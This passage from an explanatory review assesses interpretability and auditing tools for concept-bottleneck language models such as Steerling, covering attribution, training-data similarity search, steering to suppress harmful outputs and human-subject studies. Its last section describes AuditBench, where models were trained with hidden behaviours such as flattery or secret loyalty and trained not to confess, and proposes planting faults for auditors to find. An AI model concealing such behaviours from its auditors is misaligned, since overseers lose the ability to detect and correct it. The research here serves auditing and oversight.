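$$\Gamma_c=\sum_{t}k_{c,t}\,(K_c\cdot W_{y_t})$$

Here $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at position $t$, $K_c$ is its embedding, and $W_{y_t}$ is the output head's row for the token generated at that position. The program does the same for the unknown concepts and the residual, then ranks the concepts.

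The concepts' contributions add up exactly, but ranking concepts by contribution can mislead. Suppose a "neutral tone" concept adds 2 to the logit of every token, while a "sports" concept adds 1.35 to "goal" and 0.1 to "vote". "Neutral tone" ranks first for "goal", although it has no effect on the probabilities. To find out why the model wrote "goal" and not "vote", an auditor should rank the concepts by the difference between what they add to each word's logit, which is 0 for "neutral tone" and 1.25 for "sports".

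Some of the top contributors may be among the roughly 100,000 unknown concepts. After training, Guide Labs names these concepts from the tokens they promote most. On the company's own coherence measure, most unknown concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones, but a language model rated the two groups about equally crisp. For an auditor, relying on such a name is much like relying on the label of a sparse autoencoder feature.

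### Which training passages are similar

The third report lists passages from the training data, and it is the easiest to misread. Madsen and colleagues call it training data attribution but state that it measures similarity, not causation. It works as follows:

1. The program runs a chunk of the output through Steerling and averages the hidden states into one vector of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small network, the transducer, converts this into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its training target is the vector that a separate embedding model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, gives to the same text.
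3. The program searches an index of about 11 billion training chunks, which the embedding model has also turned into vectors, and returns the closest ones.

A perfect transducer would therefore give the same result as feeding the output text straight into the embedding model. Doing the same with text from any language model, or from a person, could produce an equally plausible list of "sources". Madsen and colleagues write that retrieval is meaningful if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representation, and that using the model's own encoder guarantees this. Their system compares passages in another model's embedding space, so it doesn't have that guarantee.

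When tested with 1,000 chunks from the index, the search returned the right chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compressing the index did little damage. The test didn't cover the transducer or whether the passages influenced the output.

A retrieved passage can resemble an output without having caused it. In one example from Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the passages retrieved for the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" are about Abraham Lincoln. The subject is similar, but Steerling can't have learned from them that Obama was the 44th president. Showing that a passage caused an output would require retraining the model without it or approximating that retraining, which Madsen and colleagues consider intractable at their scale.

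Similarity search is still useful for detecting copying. If Steerling outputs someone's phone number and the search finds the same number in a training document, the match is strong evidence that the number came from that document. Developers can also use the search to find passages they may want to remove before the next training run.

### Auditing and then suppressing

*Alignment Without Retraining*, published in March 2026, combines these reports with steering. In the audit stage, Guide Labs identifies the concepts active in harmful outputs, such as instructions for weapons, and retrieves similar training documents. The post says these documents "shaped" the outputs, a causal claim that the later Steerling paper doesn't make.

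In the second stage, Guide Labs either suppresses the identified concepts or copies the pattern of concept activations from a refusal, "I cannot help with that", into the model's response to the harmful prompt. On prompts from WildGuard, a dataset for testing safety, these interventions lowered the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%. The company reports a larger effect than from fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 corrective examples. That comparison involves a different base model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

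The fall from 80% to 29% measures the effect of the fix but doesn't show whether the audit helped, because copying a refusal doesn't require anyone to know which concept caused the harmful output. The post gives no separate result for suppression alone, although one caption implies that both methods reached 29%. A test of the audit would compare suppressing the concepts it identified with suppressing equally active concepts chosen at random.

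Guide Labs also doesn't report how often the edited model refused harmless requests. A model that refused every prompt would lower the harmful share to zero.

### What one can verify at the output head

Engineers who certify safety-critical software want guarantees for all inputs, not only the ones they tested. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case* proposes making neural networks in cars output human concepts partway through. Engineers could then state safety requirements in terms of those concepts and check the network in two smaller pieces.

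The second piece of a concept bottleneck, which turns concepts into an output, is easy to check if it is linear. In Steerling, a concept's activation is always between 0 and 1, so the concept can't add more to a token's logit than the dot product of the concept's embedding and the token's row. In the earlier example, "sports" had the embedding (1.0, 0.5) and "goal" had the row (1, 1), so "sports" can add at most 1.5 to the logit of "goal" in any text. The named concepts have about 3.4 billion such limits, and a computer could check them all. An auditor could confirm, for example, that no label for a demographic group directly raises "reject" over "accept" by more than 0.1 logits.

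This guarantee covers only the direct path. The transformer might still use an applicant's gender to lower the activation of "qualified", or pass gender information through the residual, and the output head's weights would not reveal either.

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) extends verification from weights to logical rules. Its classifier learns a short list of rules, and a neural network selects one for each input. If the two rules for "apple" are "red" and "red and not square", software can prove that the classifier never answers "apple" without detecting red, whichever rule the network selects.

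Debot and colleagues also prove that such a classifier can make any set of yes-or-no decisions if its list includes three particular rules: always answer yes, answer yes if every concept is present, and answer yes if no concept is present. The network can then produce either answer by choosing the right rule, so the decision is made in choosing the rule, even though each rule is readable. The researchers therefore train the rules to resemble typical combinations of concepts.

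Checking the second piece cannot establish that a concept is in the input. If a classifier detects "red" in a photograph of a blueberry, the proof about apples still holds, but the answer is wrong. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* applied post-hoc methods to image bottlenecks and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in medical images by tying each concept to a region, so that a person can see where the model detected it. For a text model, one could similarly score how much each word contributed to a concept's activation, for instance with integrated gradients.

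Auditors can at least test each concept separately. Sun and colleagues' generators identified the topic or sentiment of a text with 94% to 99% accuracy, within a percentage point of a Llama model fine-tuned for that task alone. Such tests can find a faulty detector before anyone relies on it, but they can miss leakage.

### Do people make better decisions?

The best evidence from human participants is in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the decisions of 705 people in two studies. In one, people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they identified which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong.

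Both models used just six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Some people had no help, some saw the model's answer, some saw the answer and the detected concepts, and some could also switch concepts on or off and watch the answer change.

| People's accuracy | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
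| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts was better than giving them no help, but it did not significantly raise overall accuracy above showing the answer alone in either study. Always accepting the model's answer would have given 80% accuracy.

Among the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer classified 55% correctly, compared with 68% for people who also saw the concepts. This result matters most for auditing. Seeing the concepts seems to have helped people notice the model's mistakes, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047).

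People edited concepts mostly where the model had detected them wrongly, as intended. On birds, they were right 88% of the time when they made an edit and 79% when they didn't. On emails, editing made no difference. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding these people raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the group that saw only the answer. However, the people who chose to edit may also have been more careful. Those who edited were slightly less inclined to agree that the system could outperform a novice, which may be a healthy reaction to seeing its errors.

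Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to identify. That is discouraging for language, where many concepts are matters of judgement, like "time pressure" in an email. The email study gives direct evidence about text, but only for a setup with two labels, six concepts and no side channel. Steerling can have 160 active concepts at a single token, plus a residual. The participants were also judging emails and birds, whereas an auditor has to judge the model.

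### Finding a planted fault

A better test would give auditors a model with a known fault and measure how often they find it, with and without the concept reports. Researchers already do this for ordinary models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

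The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent, because the agent might underuse the tool, fail to separate signal from noise or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A list of 160 concepts per token could easily have the same problem.

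No one appears to have published such a test for a model with built-in concepts. One could train several copies of Steerling with different hidden faults and give auditors chat alone, chat with the concept reports, or chat with reports that have shuffled concept names. Comparing the two kinds of report would show whether the names help or whether any extra information does. Only eight of Steerling's concepts are labels relevant to alignment, so the faults should include some that match a named concept and some that don't. After each diagnosis, the auditors would suppress the part they blamed, and new prompts would show whether the fault was gone and whether harmless answers had got worse.

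*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise naturally, and that results can depend heavily on how researchers plant them. Fine-tuning a fault into Steerling might also entangle its concepts further, as instruction tuning did. Putting some of the faults into the pretraining data of a smaller concept model would be better, because researchers would then know exactly which passages caused each fault and could check whether the similarity search finds them.
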